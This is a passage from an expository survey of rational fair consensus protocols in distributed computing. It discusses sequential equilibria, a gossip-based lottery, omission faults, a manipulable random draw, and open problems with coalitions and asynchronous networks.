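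Nash equilibrium does not exclude such empty threats, because players who all obey never have to carry them out. The economists Kreps and Wilson introduced a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be the best available at every point in the game, including points that only a deviation could lead to. Players cannot calculate their beliefs at those points in the usual way, because the points have probability zero under the plan. The definition instead derives these beliefs by letting every player make random mistakes with small probability and then shrinking that probability towards zero.

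Halpern and Vilaça choose the mistakes so that a player who deviates will almost always also refuse to decide. A player who detects somebody else's lie then concludes that the liar has already ruined consensus. It loses nothing more by refusing to decide, so the threat to refuse is credible. They also instruct a player who has itself deviated to refuse to decide if it knows that somebody has noticed, and otherwise to continue in whatever way is most likely to look honest. Theorem 4 states that the extended protocol is a sequential equilibrium under the conditions of Theorem 3.

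This meets the formal definition, but it depends on the strange belief that a liar might also refuse. A player who lies to get its own value chosen wants consensus, so it has good reason not to refuse. Halpern and Vilaça justify the belief by saying that someone crazy enough to deviate might be crazy enough to refuse as well. If player 3 instead believed the liar was rational, it would again have to consider how many others had noticed the lie, and the threat would be credible only if player 3 were sure that someone else would carry it out.

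### Fair consensus by gossip

In the protocol of Halpern and Vilaça, everyone sends a message to everyone else in every round. With a million players, that is about a trillion messages per round. *Rational Fair Consensus in the GOSSIP Model* (Clementi, Gualà and colleagues, 2018) studies networks in which each player can contact only one other player per round, to send or request information. Its protocol reaches fair consensus in a number of rounds proportional to log n, and total communication grows as n(log n)³ instead of n².

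The protocol also picks a player at random, by a kind of lottery:

1. Every player secretly plans a few votes. Each vote is a random number below n³ for a randomly chosen recipient.
2. Every player asks a few random others for their plans and writes them down. If somebody does not answer, the player treats that player's votes as zero.
3. The players send their votes. Each adds up the votes it has received, keeping the remainder after division by n³.
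4. The player with the smallest total wins. News of the winner's total, its value and the votes behind them spreads by gossip.
5. The players compare what they have heard with a few random others, and check the winner's votes against the plans they wrote down. Any mismatch makes the protocol fail.

A coalition cannot fake a low total, because somebody outside it has almost certainly written down the plans that would expose the lie. It also cannot steer its members' real totals, because each total almost certainly includes a vote from an honest player whose plan no colluder has seen. This second guarantee requires the coalition to be much smaller than n/log n, because each colluder can look at about log n plans and a larger coalition could see too many of them.

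Clementi and colleagues let an adversary pick the faulty players in the worst possible way, so they need no probability distribution over failures. The faulty players may make up any fixed fraction of the total below 100%. But the adversary must pick them before the protocol starts, and everyone else keeps running to the end. No player can therefore crash after reaching only some of the others, which is the kind of crash the ex post impossibility proof relies on. The protocol must still withstand a rational player who pretends to be faulty.

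The equilibrium is also approximate. Clementi and colleagues show that at least one member of any permitted coalition does not gain, but they exclude the small share of runs in which the lottery does not work as planned. These runs become less likely as n grows.

### Players who lose messages

Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to omission faults. When a message from player 1 to player 2 disappears, nobody can tell which of them is at fault, so the protocol tracks links instead of players. Once player 2 misses a message from player 1, the two permanently stop communicating. A player that has lost more than t links must be faulty, because at least one of those links led to a nonfaulty player. It then withdraws without deciding.

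Zhang and colleagues' protocol takes t + 4 rounds and requires n > 2t + 1, compared with t + 1 rounds and n > t + 1 for crashes. The extra players ensure that everyone still taking part has working links to at least two non-faulty players, which is enough to recover the secret numbers. In return, the protocol guarantees that even faulty players never decide a different value from the rest. The claim that it is a Nash equilibrium depends on the assumption that players cannot guess one another's preferences or predict which links will fail. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption blindness, and it is similar to uniformity and reachability.

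The draw itself has a weakness. Each player secretly picks a random number, and the value of the player with the second-highest number wins. The proof says that a player gains nothing by choosing its number deliberately, because it does not know the other numbers. But it does not need to know them. Suppose that five players are in the draw and that the other four pick evenly between 0 and 1. A player who chooses 0.75 comes second if exactly one of the others picks a higher number, which happens with probability

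4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.42.

An honest random choice would win with probability 0.2. The others cannot detect the manipulation, because an honest player could also have picked 0.75. The protocol as described is therefore not an equilibrium when players know the range of the numbers. Adding up the numbers and using the remainder, as Halpern and Vilaça do, would remove the problem.

### Coalitions and unpredictable delays

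Halpern and Vilaça say that a small variant of their protocol also withstands coalitions, but they omit the proof, which they expect to be much more complicated. The variant would at least have to share the random numbers differently. In the original protocol, two colluders who pool their heights in round 1 can immediately recover every secret number, so a variant that withstands k colluders would have to require at least k + 1 heights to recover a number.

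Reachability also becomes harder to satisfy, because information now has to reach a survivor without the help of any colluder. In an extreme case, k players collude, one other player may crash, and only one player remains. Information held by the player who may crash can then reach the remaining player only directly. That direct transmission has to succeed with probability at least 90% when three of five players collude, and at least 99.5% when 98 of a hundred do, although there is still only one route. Halpern and Vilaça conclude that the reachability assumption is appropriate if k + t is not a large fraction of n.

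Without crashes, an equilibrium can withstand much larger coalitions. Afek and colleagues note that with two possible values, it can withstand n − 2 colluders for any n. They leave the case of three or more values open.

All the fair protocols in this section assume a synchronous network. The protocol for crashes depends on this in every round, because a player who hears nothing from another reports a crash. If messages could be late, an honest player might report a crash that never happened, and the next message from the player reported as crashed would make everyone refuse to decide. Halpern and Vilaça hope for an approximate equilibrium in asynchronous networks, based on randomised protocols that reach consensus with high probability. Zhang and colleagues list coalitions and asynchronous networks as open problems for omission faults. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli combine coalitions, crashes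 and partial synchrony, but their players want a disagreement, so their results do not show how to keep a draw fair among players who want to agree.
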